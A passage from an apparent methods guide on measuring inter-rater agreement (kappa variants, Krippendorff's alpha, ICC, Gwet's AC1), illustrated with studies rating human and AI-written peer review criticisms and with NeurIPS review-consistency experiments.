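Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the five levels, so it treats a 1 and a 5 as the same disagreement as a 4 and a 5. Lamichhane and Yue give a version with quadratic weights that accounts for the order. It averages the squared differences between raters on each item, then across items. It divides this by the average squared difference expected from the pooled ratings and subtracts the result from 1. For actionability in the pruning example, this gives 0.88, because raters disagree only on Comment C, while randomly paired ratings would often be a 1 and a 5. Interval alpha is 0.90. With only three comments, these figures are useful for little more than checking the arithmetic.

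Another common solution is to calculate weighted kappa for each pair of raters and average the results.

### Missing ratings

Suppose Rater 3 had skipped Comment C. The ratings would be three 5s, three 1s, and a 2 and a 4 for Comment C. Researchers could then use the ordinary Fleiss' kappa only if they dropped Comment C, which would remove the only disagreement and produce a perfect score.

Alpha can use the remaining ratings. It weights each item by its number of ratings, so Comment C, with 2 of the 8 ratings, gets a quarter of the weight in the average disagreement, and interval alpha is 0.87. The formula in *TripleGrader* also accepts unequal numbers of raters but weights every item equally, so Comment C counts for a third and the result is 0.79. Both methods are defensible, but the choice between them can noticeably change the result in a small study.

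An item with only one rating can't be used to calculate agreement, because there is no other rating to compare it with. Hughes works through an example with 12 items and four raters in which seven of the 48 ratings are missing. One item has only one rating, so the program leaves it out.

In peer review, the number of reviewers normally varies from paper to paper. This is partly why Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) chose ordinal alpha for *PRAIB*, their comparison of human and model-written reviews. Among human reviewers, alpha for the papers' overall ratings was 0.34 at ICLR and 0.24 at NeurIPS.

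No formula can correct for the reasons ratings are missing. If raters skip the comments they find hardest, the remaining comments will show more agreement than the full set would have. Researchers should therefore report how many ratings are missing and for which items.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) comes from the analysis of variance, a method for splitting the spread in a set of numbers into parts. It treats levels as numbers and asks how much of the spread in the ratings comes from real differences between items:

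ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance from raters and error)

In the example, the variance within items is half the average squared difference between A and B, or 0.40 / 2 = 0.20. The variance between items is calculated from the average of each comment's two ratings. These 20 averages have a variance of 0.884, of which 0.10 is rater error, because averaging two ratings halves the error variance of 0.20. The remaining 0.784 is the variance between items, so the ICC is 0.784 / (0.784 + 0.20) = 0.80.

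This is almost the same as interval alpha (0.79), as expected, because Hughes shows that alpha with squared differences estimates the same quantity when the ratings follow the standard statistical model. Quadratic kappa is also closely related, which is the main theoretical argument for quadratic weights.

The ICC can also describe the reliability of an average, which is often what a study uses. If the group averages A's and B's ratings, only 0.10 of the 0.884 is error, so the ICC of the average is 0.784 / 0.884 = 0.89. For an average of *k* raters the formula is:

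ICC of the average = *k* × ICC / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC)

Schmidt and colleagues report both kinds of figure for their graded search results. Alpha was 0.571 for a single contractor's grade, and the ICC of the panel average was 0.802. These figures are consistent, since the formula above turns a single-rater reliability of 0.571 into 0.80 for an average of three raters. A study that reports 0.80 for averages therefore doesn't show better agreement among its raters than a study that reports 0.57 for single ratings.

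James lists six versions of the ICC. The number after the comma shows whether the figure is for one rating (1) or an average (*k*), and the number before it shows the design:

- ICC(1,1) and ICC(1,*k*): different raters may score different items. The calculation above uses this design.
- ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,*k*): the same raters score every item, and they stand for a larger group of possible raters.
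- ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,*k*): the same raters score every item, and only these raters matter. The figure measures consistency, which ignores constant differences between them.

The choice among the three single-rating versions matters a great deal when one rater is stricter than another, but it makes little difference in the example, where all three fall between 0.79 and 0.80.

### Perfect correlation without agreement

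Suppose a strict rater replaces Rater B and always scores one level lower than A, giving a 4 where A gives a 5 and a 1 where A gives a 2. The two never choose the same level, but they rank the comments in the same order.

| Measure | A and B | A and the strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 60% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.45 | -0.28 |
| Linear kappa | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.79 | 0.65 |
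| Ordinal alpha | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| ICC(2,1), agreement | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| ICC(3,1), consistency | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and it is 1 when they fit any rising line exactly. Spearman correlation uses only the order of the scores. Both are 1 if a strict rater, B, always scores a fixed amount below rater A, so neither can detect that B's scores are all too low or that A's are all too high.

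Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency from psychology, has the same limitation and would be 1 here too. It is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha despite the shared name, so when a paper reports only "alpha", readers can't tell which measure it used.

The two raters in the table never agree, yet their quadratic kappa is 0.65, which is fairly high. The score is high because their ratings are always one level apart, a small gap compared with those that random ratings would produce. Anyone who reports quadratic kappa should also report percent agreement.

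A constant difference between raters can bias a comparison of models, depending on the study's design. If A and the strict rater both score every comment from two models, the strict rater lowers both models' averages equally and the comparison is still fair. If A scores one model and the strict rater scores the other, the first model will appear a full level better even if the two are equally good. A correlation or an ICC for consistency would not show this bias.

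### Choosing a measure

The choice depends mainly on the type of scale, the number of raters and whether ratings are missing:

| Type of scale | Two raters, none missing | Three or more raters, none missing | Some ratings missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels without an order | Cohen's kappa | Fleiss' kappa | Nominal alpha |
| Ordered levels | Weighted kappa | Ordinal alpha | Ordinal alpha |
| Numbers with equal steps | ICC for agreement | ICC for agreement | Interval alpha |

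A scale from 1 to 5 with a written anchor for each level belongs in the middle row. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also recommends weighted kappa or alpha for ordered levels. For continuous scores, it suggests reporting the ICC with the average size of the differences, which is 0.4 levels for A and B. This average is worth reporting for ordered levels too, since readers can understand it without knowing statistics.

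Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard*, propose using alpha for everything, because it works with any number of raters, any type of scale and missing ratings. This would be simpler, and different studies would at least use the same family of formulas. But alpha with ordered distances is hard to interpret, because its value depends on the distance function as well as on the raters. Artstein and Poesio favor weighted, alpha-like measures for many language tasks but concede that using them makes agreement values harder to interpret.

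For a study with four categories and five levels, ordinal alpha is a sensible default, reported with percent agreement. Better still, researchers can publish the table of rating combinations, or the individual ratings if there are more than two raters, so that readers can calculate other measures themselves.

### Why each category needs its own figure

Agreement on actionability is a poor guide to agreement on helpfulness. In the pruning example, Fleiss' kappa is 0.55 for actionability and 0.27 for helpfulness, although the same three people rated the same three comments. Krippendorff's instructions, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*, treat alpha as a measure for one variable at a time.

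Pooling all the ratings can hide such differences and also make raters appear to agree when they don't. Suppose two raters score many comments on two categories. Each flips a coin between 4 and 5 for grounding, and between 1 and 2 for verifiability. Within each category, kappa is 0, since the ratings have nothing to do with the comments. But if the researchers pool the two categories, quadratic kappa is 0.90. Ratings drawn at random from the pool often pair a 5 with a 1, so the raters' one-point disagreements look small by comparison. The raters agree only that one category usually scores higher than the other.

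Averaging the separate figures avoids that mistake but can still mislead. In TADDLE, the raters also marked six kinds of defect in the 90 reviews. Kappa was 0.94 for unprofessional language, 0.70 for unsupported claims, 0.55 for bias, 0.38 for factual errors about the paper, 0.19 for carelessness and -0.03 for criticism that gave authors no way forward. The average, 0.455, is far from most of these values. Raters can easily spot hostile wording in a review, but they have to check the paper to find a factual error.

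The two lowest figures are also the least certain. Duan and Li count only five cases of carelessness and three of unconstructive criticism, which they say is too few for a reliable kappa.

### How certain is the figure?

An agreement figure from 20 comments would change if the group happened to pick 20 others. A confidence interval shows by roughly how much. The most common way to calculate one is the bootstrap, which uses the data to imitate drawing new samples:

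1. Draw 20 comments at random from the 20 in the study, putting each one back before the next draw. Some comments will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Keep all the ratings of each comment together, and calculate the agreement for this new set.
3. Repeat this a thousand times or more.
4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is the 95% interval.

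Researchers draw whole items, keeping both ratings of a comment together, because drawing the ratings separately would break up the pairs used to measure agreement.

Hughes uses a slightly simpler version that recalculates only the observed disagreement and keeps the expected disagreement fixed. For interval alpha in the example, the result is then easy to work out by hand. Each draw has a 40% chance of picking one of the eight comments on which A and B differed. In 95% of the repeats or slightly more, between 4 and 12 of the 20 draws will pick one of these comments, so interval alpha ranges from 0.69 to 0.90. Nominal alpha ranges from 0.19 to 0.73, so with 20 comments the researchers could hardly tell poor agreement from good. Four times as many comments would roughly halve the width of both ranges.

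A single item can have a large effect on alpha in a small sample. In Hughes's example with 12 items, nominal alpha is 0.74, with an interval from 0.46 to 1.00. The four raters gave one item four different labels. Without that item, alpha would be 0.86, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.00. Readers should know about this effect, but it doesn't justify deleting the item.

In Hughes's simulations, a bootstrap procedure that Krippendorff had recommended produced 95% intervals that were far too narrow, containing the true value about 74% of the time. Two other R packages use that procedure, so it's worth checking which method a program uses before trusting a narrow interval.

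Drawing new items also doesn't show what would happen with new raters. Schmidt and colleagues give an interval of 0.535 to 0.604 for their alpha of 0.571, and also recalculated alpha with each contractor left out in turn. It stayed between 0.554 and 0.581, so no single contractor was responsible for the result. This check is much weaker with two or three raters, and the only real test then is to recruit more.

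Duan and Li give no interval for their quadratic kappa of 0.73. Applying Hughes's simpler approach to the published counts gives roughly 0.64 to 0.82, assuming the 90 reviews are independent. They aren't entirely independent, because they cover only ten papers, with nine reviews of each, and a rater who misunderstands a paper may misjudge all nine of its reviews. A bootstrap that resamples whole papers instead of single reviews would account for this, and would probably give a wider interval. The same applies to any study in which raters score many comments on a few papers.

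## Why can the same ratings look reliable and unreliable?

Two raters can agree on nine items out of ten and still have a kappa not far above zero. This happens when ratings are skewed, meaning that the great majority fall on one level. Skew is common in ratings of research outputs. For example, most criticisms in a decent review are correct, so raters seldom have reason to mark one as wrong. Skew lowers kappa but raises a rival coefficient called AC1, so the choice of coefficient can decide whether a study looks reliable.

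### Two sets of ratings with 90% agreement

Suppose two raters, A and B, judge two sets of 100 review comments, answering yes or no to whether each comment is correct. About half the comments in the balanced set are correct, and nearly all of those in the skewed set are.

| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both said yes | 45 | 88 |
| Both said no | 45 | 2 |
| Only A said yes | 5 | 5 |
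| Only B said yes | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

In the balanced set, each rater said yes to half the comments, so unrelated ratings would match 50% of the time. The raters agreed 90% of the time, which is 40 points above chance out of a possible 50. In the skewed set, each rater said yes to 93% of the comments, so unrelated ratings would match 87% of the time (0.93² + 0.07²). The raters again agreed 90% of the time, but this is only 3 points above chance out of a possible 13.

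A mild imbalance lowers kappa only slightly. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* reports that, at 90% agreement, kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.76 when joint yeses outnumber joint noes by 2.6 to 1. The ratio in the skewed set is much higher, at 44 to 1.

Kappa for the skewed set also depends heavily on the two comments that both raters rejected. It would be -0.05 if both had accepted those two, and 0.39 if both had rejected two more. Percent agreement is 90% in all three cases.

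Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, credits Domenic Cicchetti and Alvan Feinstein with pointing out this paradox in 1990. Cicchetti and Feinstein also described a second paradox, in which kappa rises because the raters differ in how often they say yes. If B had said no in all ten disputes in the skewed set, B would be clearly stricter than A, which is a fault in the ratings, but kappa would rise from 0.23 to 0.26.

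### Gwet's AC1

Kilem Gwet, a statistician, proposed AC1 as a coefficient that stays high when raters agree on skewed data. It uses the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For yes-or-no ratings, the estimate is:

chance agreement = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of all ratings, from both raters, that are yes. In the balanced set, chance agreement is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. In the skewed set, it is 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.13, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13) = 0.89. (With more than two levels, multiply each level's share of the ratings by one minus that share, add up the results and divide by the number of levels minus one.)

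The formula assumes that a rater either knows the answer or guesses yes or no with equal probability. Two raters can then match by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and they will match in half of those cases. Guessing can't be observed directly, so Gwet estimates how often it happens from the spread of the ratings. Raters who always guessed would say yes half the time, so a very lopsided set of ratings suggests little guessing. The estimated share of cases with guessing is 4 × *p* × (1 − *p*), and half of that is the chance agreement in the formula.

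An example illustrates Gwet's objection to kappa. Suppose each rater knows the answer for 70% of comments and guesses on the rest, so each is right 85% of the time. They will match on 74.5% of comments, whether correct comments are common or rare. But kappa is 0.49 if half the comments are correct and 0.15 if 95% are, even though the raters are equally skilled in both cases. AC1 is 0.49 when half are correct and 0.63 when 95% are. Under Gwet's definition, which leaves out every match that involved a guess, the true reliability is 0.66 in both cases. AC1 is therefore close to the true reliability when the data are skewed, which is the case it was designed for, and too low when they are balanced.

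Gwet also ran simulations in which the true answer was yes in 95% of cases. On average, kappa was 32% to 60% below the true reliability, while AC1 was at most about 2% below it.

In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), who include Gwet, compare the two statistics on real diagnoses of personality disorders. Four pairs of raters agreed on schizoid personality disorder in 88% to 100% of cases. For the three pairs that disagreed at least once, kappa ranged from 0.57 to 0.74 and AC1 from 0.76 to 0.84. They argue that clinicians need figures in line with how often the raters agreed, because a poor figure undermines confidence in the diagnoses.

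### The case against AC1

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) is the probability that two raters whose ratings are unrelated would *disagree*. In the skewed set, such raters would agree 87% of the time and disagree 13% of the time, and AC1 subtracts the 13% where kappa subtracts the 87%. As a result, they would get an AC1 of 0.85, which makes the real raters' 0.89 look much less impressive.

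AC1 can be high even when two raters agree as little as possible given how often each says yes. Vach and Gerke take two raters who each say yes to 90% of items but never say no to the same one. They agree on 80% of items, the minimum at those rates. AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is -0.11.

In the skewed set, AC1 falls slightly as the raters jointly reject more comments, although it should rise when they get better at finding the same bad ones. AC1 is 0.885 with the two comments they jointly rejected. It would be 0.890 if they had jointly rejected none and 0.880 if they had jointly rejected four.

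Gwet's main example has the same problem. Two raters say whether each of 125 people has a trait. They both say yes for 118 people and disagree about the other seven, so they agree on 94.4% of people but never agree that someone lacks the trait. AC1 is 0.94 and kappa is slightly negative. Gwet treats it as obvious that such raters should count as highly reliable, but their ratings don't help anyone who needs to find the people without the trait.

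Vach and Gerke also find Gwet's simulations unconvincing. Gwet defined the true reliability using the same assumptions about guessing that underlie AC1, so AC1 was bound to be close to it.

The raters who are right 85% of the time show why a low kappa can be fair. When 95% of comments are correct, such a rater wrongly rejects about 14 of every 100 comments and rightly rejects about four, so fewer than a quarter of the rejections are right. The rater is as skilled as before, but a rejection is now much weaker evidence that a comment is wrong, and the fall in kappa from 0.49 to 0.15 reflects this.

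This seems the stronger argument for studies of research outputs, since researchers usually ask for a correctness rating in order to find the criticisms that are wrong. If they only want to know how often a second rater would have given the same answer, percent agreement is enough. Still, a low kappa on skewed data does not prove that the raters are poor. With two joint noes out of 100, there is very little evidence either way about how well they recognize a bad comment.

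A simpler solution is to report agreement separately for each answer. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends this measure, called specific agreement, as the most informative one for yes-or-no ratings. For the answer no, it is:

specific agreement = 2 × joint noes / (2 × joint noes + disagreements)

Specific agreement for no is 90 / 100 = 90% in the balanced set and 4 / 14 = 29% in the skewed set. In the skewed set, then, when one rater rejected a comment, the other also rejected it only 29% of the time. If their ratings were unrelated, that figure would be 7%. Specific agreement for yes in the skewed set is 95%. Together, 29% and 95% describe the skewed set much better than either 0.23 or 0.89 does.

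### Real ratings with the same conflict

The same pattern appears on a large scale in Kim and colleagues' study of scientific reviews. The study used 82 papers (38 in the physical sciences, 30 in biology and 14 in health) that had published peer reviews and a public version from before review, so AI systems could review the same manuscript as the human reviewers. For each paper, the researchers took up to three human reviews and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each write one review with at most five criticisms.

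The 45 scientists who rated the resulting 2,960 criticisms included 23 faculty members and nine doctoral students. The researchers matched them to papers by subfield, sending each candidate a list of ten papers and asking which ones they felt qualified to judge. The scientists had written instructions but no training session. They could tell which criticisms came from AI because those followed a fixed structure of claim, quotations and comments.

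They judged correctness, significance and evidence in that order. For correctness, the main point had to be both correct and clearly stated, and raters had to choose "Not Correct" if they had any slight doubt. For significance, the middle level was for points such as typos, and the lowest was for points so minor that the reviewer should have left them out. Agreement at the later stages covers only the criticisms that both raters had let through, so the number of items shrinks:

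| Question | Items | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Significance | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Evidence | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The scientists agreed most on significance as measured by kappa, but least as measured by AC1 or percent agreement. Kim and colleagues use AC1 as their main measure because the ratings are so skewed, and they conclude that judgements of correctness and evidence are largely consistent across raters.

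The published figures are detailed enough to work out the counts behind two of the lines:

| | Correctness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters said yes | 743 | 505 |
| Both raters said no | 36 | 8 |
| Raters disagreed | 129 | 70 |
| Specific agreement for yes | 92% | 94% |
| Specific agreement for no | 36% | 19% |
| AC1 if the ratings were unrelated | 0.75 | 0.84 |

When one scientist rated a criticism correct, a second usually agreed, but when the first rated it "Not Correct", the second agreed only 36% of the time. That is about three times the rate expected by chance, so the ratings contain some information, but one scientist's "Not Correct" is weak evidence that a criticism is wrong.

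The raters were much more consistent about AI criticisms than about human ones. Kappa for correctness was 0.47 for AI and 0.12 for humans, and specific agreement on "no" works out at 54% and 20%. AC1 was almost the same for both, at 0.84 and 0.81. Perhaps a criticism that comes with quotations is easier to check, or perhaps raters disagreed about when a loosely worded human remark counts as "clearly stated". The size of the gap is uncertain because the raters agreed on "no" for only 25 AI criticisms and 11 human ones, from 27 papers.

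One of the study's main results is that the scientists accepted, on average, 92.3% of the criticisms from the human reviewer they rated best on each paper and 86.2% of those from GPT-5.2. These percentages are good evidence of how often an expert rejects each reviewer's criticisms, but poorer evidence of which criticisms are wrong, because two experts who each reject 10% may reject largely different ones.

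**Significance.** The two coefficients are closer here because the ratings are less skewed. Unrelated ratings would match about 42% of the time, and the scientists agreed on 60% of the criticisms, so they shared some sense of what matters. Both coefficients ignore the order of the three levels, and the published figures don't show how many of the 298 disagreements were only one level apart rather than between "significant" and "not significant".

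The study's main result depends on this line. Kim and colleagues call a criticism fully positive if it is correct, has the highest level of significance and comes with sufficient evidence. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on this measure, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer. Random disagreement between raters would tend to shrink such a gap, but a shared preference for the style of AI criticisms could create one, and agreement coefficients would not detect this preference.

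The stages also make agreement look higher than it would over the whole task. The raters gave the same answers to the first two questions on 481 (53%) of the 908 criticisms.

The evidence line has the highest AC1 and the lowest kappa. The scientists' ratings matched 88.0% of the time, but unrelated ratings with the same skew would match 86.3%. Their AC1 of 0.86 is barely above the 0.84 that unrelated ratings would get. The ratings show that experts seldom ask for more evidence once they have accepted a criticism as correct and worth making. There is almost no data on whether they would agree on which criticisms need more, since both raters asked for more evidence in only eight cases.

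### Where the labels and thresholds come from

Kim and colleagues label their AC1 values for correctness and evidence "almost perfect". The kappas for the same ratings get the labels "fair" and "slight". All these labels come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
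| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch gave no evidence for these boundaries, which they called "clearly arbitrary" and offered as benchmarks for discussing one example. In that example, two neurologists sorted patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They agreed on 64 of 149 patients from Winnipeg and 33 of 69 from New Orleans. Kappa, calculated from the published tables, is 0.21 for Winnipeg and 0.30 for New Orleans, so both results count as "fair", though one fewer match in Winnipeg would have made that result "slight".

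The labels were also meant for kappa, but Wongpakaran and colleagues apply them to AC1 too, so the same pair of raters has "moderate" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by AC1. Vach and Gerke object that AC1 is usually higher than kappa, often by a lot, so the same label describes much weaker agreement when it is applied to AC1. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, also call the labels inappropriate for AC1. On the skewed set, two raters whose ratings were unrelated would have an AC1 labeled "almost perfect".

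The other widely used thresholds come from Klaus Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis*, which recommends relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.800 and treats 0.667 as the lowest value that can support even tentative conclusions. These are stricter than the labels of Landis and Koch, under which 0.667 already counts as "substantial" agreement. Krippendorff says the standard should depend on how serious a wrong conclusion would be, so he did not mean the thresholds to suit every study equally, though researchers who quote them often omit this.

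If 0.667 were a general pass mark, all four categories in RevUtil would fail, and so would all five groups of students in *ReviewScore*. The best of these groups, time series, would miss it by 0.004. It would be odd to call that group's ratings useless and treat another group's as reliable because it reached 0.67.

No single value of an agreement coefficient can serve as a pass mark, because the coefficient depends on much more than the raters. Raters who are each right 85% of the time have a kappa of 0.49 when there are two equally common answers. With five equally common answers, and mistakes spread evenly among the wrong ones, their kappa would be 0.66. With two answers, and 95% of the comments being rated correct, it would be 0.15. These kappas are labelled "moderate", "substantial" and "slight", even though the raters are equally accurate in all three cases. The choice of weights can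 matter just as much. For reasons like these, Geijer and colleagues warn against comparing kappas between studies except in broad terms.

What counts as good agreement also depends on how the ratings will be used, as *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a teaching page from the University of York, notes. A kappa of 0.5 may be enough to compare two models' average ratings over a thousand comments, but it would be too low to justify telling an author, based on one rater's judgment, that a particular criticism is wrong.

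### What to publish, and what to decide in advance

Skewed ratings are a further reason to publish the full table of rating pairs for each category. For two raters and a yes-or-no question, the table has only four numbers. Kim and colleagues published enough figures for readers to reconstruct most of the table for correctness and evidence, but not for significance. A three-by-three table for significance would have shown how serious the disagreements were. For scales with several levels, *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2025) also advises calculating kappa for each level separately, because a high overall kappa can hide a level on which the raters hardly agree.

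Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting at least two coefficients, which should support the same conclusion. When ratings are skewed, kappa and AC1 often don't. A large gap between them is a reason to look at the counts rather than pick the higher figure.

Researchers should choose their main coefficient, and not only its weights, before they see the ratings. Otherwise they can calculate several and emphasize the most flattering. In the skewed set, a paper's summary could report agreement on the same 100 pairs of ratings as 90%, 0.89 or 0.23. Kim and colleagues largely avoid this problem by reporting all three measures, but they justify AC1 by the skew in their own ratings, so readers cannot tell whether they would have chosen it anyway. A small pilot usually reveals skew early enough to plan for it. If researchers change the coefficient later, they should report the planned one as well.

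A pilot also lets the researchers fix the underlying problem, which is that the sample contains too few wrong criticisms. If about one criticism in ten is wrong, a random sample of 100 contains only about ten wrong ones. The researchers could add criticisms with known errors, or have a second person rate every criticism the first rater rejected and a random sample of the rest. Kappa from such a sample applies only to that mixture and will usually be higher than for ordinary reviews, so the researchers have to report how they chose the items. But the raters will have judged enough bad criticisms to show whether they can recognize them.

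## What does low agreement mean when the judgement is subjective?

Low agreement shows that the ratings depend on who gave them, but it doesn't show why. The raters may have been careless or unqualified, the instructions may have been unclear, the items may have lacked information the raters needed, or informed experts may have valued different things. Only the last is subjectivity in the usual sense. Researchers can often tell the four causes apart, but they need more than an agreement coefficient.

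### Telling the four causes apart

The raters in the pruning example gave Comment C ("It is unclear whether the method would still work on larger networks") a 3, a 4 and a 2 for helpfulness. Any of the four causes could have produced those scores:

| Cause | What may have happened | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Careless or unqualified rating | A rater skimmed the comment or doesn't know how pruning experiments work | The rater can't defend the score and also disagrees with others on easy items |
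| Unclear instructions | One rater counts an implied experiment as help, another doesn't | The raters' reasons show different readings of "helpfulness", and one new rule settles many items |
| Missing information | The raters can't see whether the paper makes a claim about larger networks | The reasons contain guesses, and the scores converge once raters get the relevant page |
| Different values | One rater wants every pruning method tested at scale, another is content with a careful small study | The raters accept each other's facts but keep their scores |

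Test-retest reliability helps distinguish differing standards from carelessness, because a rater with settled standards will mostly give the same scores after a few weeks, while a careless one won't. However, an unqualified rater may repeat the same mistake every time, and an attentive rater may change scores for good reasons. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), raters labeled the same texts before and after the main task, so some of the changes in their labels may be due to learning.

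A person's repeated ratings can also be similar in ways that a simple count of matches does not capture. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one person labeled passages of ancient texts several times. In two of the texts, a label started in the same place in two runs no more often than chance, but it started one piece earlier or later about twice as often as chance. The person had gone through much the same sequence of labels, slightly out of step.

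A score of 2 is easier to assess when the rater gives a reason, such as "the paper only claims to work on small networks". *VariErr NLI* (2024) uses written reasons to identify errors. Four raters judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. In a second round, they judged whether their own and the others' explanations were valid. A label counted as a legitimate reading of the item if at least one rater who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation for it, and as an error otherwise.

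The same method would work for review comments, but it catches only mistakes that raters are willing to admit. A confident misunderstanding still counts as a difference of opinion.

Having raters discuss their scores after scoring independently can show why they disagreed. If Rater 1 raises a score after Rater 2 points to a sentence in the paper, they disagreed because Rater 1 had missed a fact. If they agree on every fact and still give different scores, they probably have different values. Researchers should record why each score changed, because people also change their scores to end an argument.

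Careless raters tend to disagree across all categories, while a badly defined category mainly lowers agreement on that category. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found both patterns in labels for political text in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In every batch, raters confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels. The researchers attributed this to the indirect way people express criticism in that setting. Kappa also fell from 0.92 to 0.60 over the project, which the researchers blamed on the rating process because confusion rose between all pairs of labels in the later batches.

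### How far experts normally agree

Before calling an agreement figure low, researchers need to know what experts usually achieve. The best-known evidence comes from NeurIPS, which twice had two independent committees review about a tenth of its submissions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analyze the experiment they ran as program chairs in 2014. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe the larger one from 2021. The last three rows below follow from the published counts:

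| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Specific agreement on "accept" | 51% | 49% |
| Specific agreement on "reject" | 82% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If the committees had picked papers at random, the share would have been about 77%, so they agreed much more than they would have by chance. The figure for 2014 is uncertain because each committee accepted fewer than 50 of the papers. The 2021 figures count as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27% of decisions instead of 23%.

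A yes-or-no decision exaggerates some disagreements, because two committees with nearly the same opinion of a paper can reach opposite decisions. In 2021, the chairs marked which of their decisions could easily have gone the other way. Counting those cases as agreement reduces the disagreement from 23% to 16%. But for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two still reached opposite decisions.

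Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed the chairs of disputed papers the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. They received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee was right. Some comments described real differences over the value of a contribution. Others described one committee missing an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had found, so some of the disagreement came from error rather than subjective judgement.

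This matters for a widely quoted result from the 2014 experiment. Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to split each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality that all the reviewers see + the reviewer's general strictness + a remainder particular to that reviewer and paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once strictness is removed, the remainder accounts for half the variation, and the study describes this remainder as subjective opinion. But a reviewer who misread a proof or skimmed the paper would add to it too. Each reviewer scored a paper only once, so the model can't separate taste from error.

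The reviewers' shared judgement may also be weaker than the model's estimate. If one reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.50, the average of three has a reliability of 0.75, by the formula for averages given earlier. The two committees' average scores correlated at only 0.55. The model's 0.50 is a prediction for two single reviewers, although Cortes and Lawrence treat 0.55 as a good match for it. Perhaps discussion led reviewers on the same committee to influence each other's scores, which would inflate the model's estimate of their shared judgement.

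Similar problems arise when experts rate reviews, a task closer to the one in the pruning example. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues collected 24,638 ratings of 9,870 reviews from NeurIPS 2022 participants. The raters used five-point scales to score each review's understanding of the paper, coverage, substantiation and constructiveness, and a seven-point scale to score its overall quality.

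The researchers measured disagreement by taking pairs of people who had rated the same two reviews and checking whether they preferred the same one. They preferred different ones in 28% of cases on overall quality and in 28% to 32% on the four categories. Random scores would give 50%. These figures leave out ties, which made up 29% of the comparisons on overall quality and up to 40% on the categories. Reviewers of papers at NeurIPS 2016 disagreed at a similar rate, 25% to 30%.

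Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether the raters disagreed because they weighed the categories differently. They fitted a single rule for all raters that predicted the overall score from the four category scores. Raters' actual overall scores differed from the predictions by about 0.45 levels on average, which is fairly small on a seven-level scale. The raters also disagreed about as often on individual categories as on overall quality. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to arise before raters weigh the categories, although a halo effect could produce the same pattern.

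An experiment in the same study found that raters shared a bias toward longer reviews, which agreement figures would miss. The researchers lengthened ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 by adding repetition and other useless text. Of 458 raters, those who saw the long versions gave them an average of 4.29 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the originals. The long versions also scored 0.83 of a level higher for coverage on a five-level scale, although they covered nothing new.

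Authors had a different bias, in favor of reviews that recommended acceptance. Across 418 pairs of reviews with similar lengths and similar scores from other raters, authors rated the review recommending rejection 1.4 levels lower than the one recommending acceptance.

These results and the studies of review comments described earlier, where alpha mostly fell between 0.25 and 0.66, suggest that an alpha of 0.4 is ordinary for expert judgements of research. An alpha of 0.4 is therefore a poor reason to single out a study for criticism, though the raters may still have made many mistakes.

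### When the same raters agree on one question and not another

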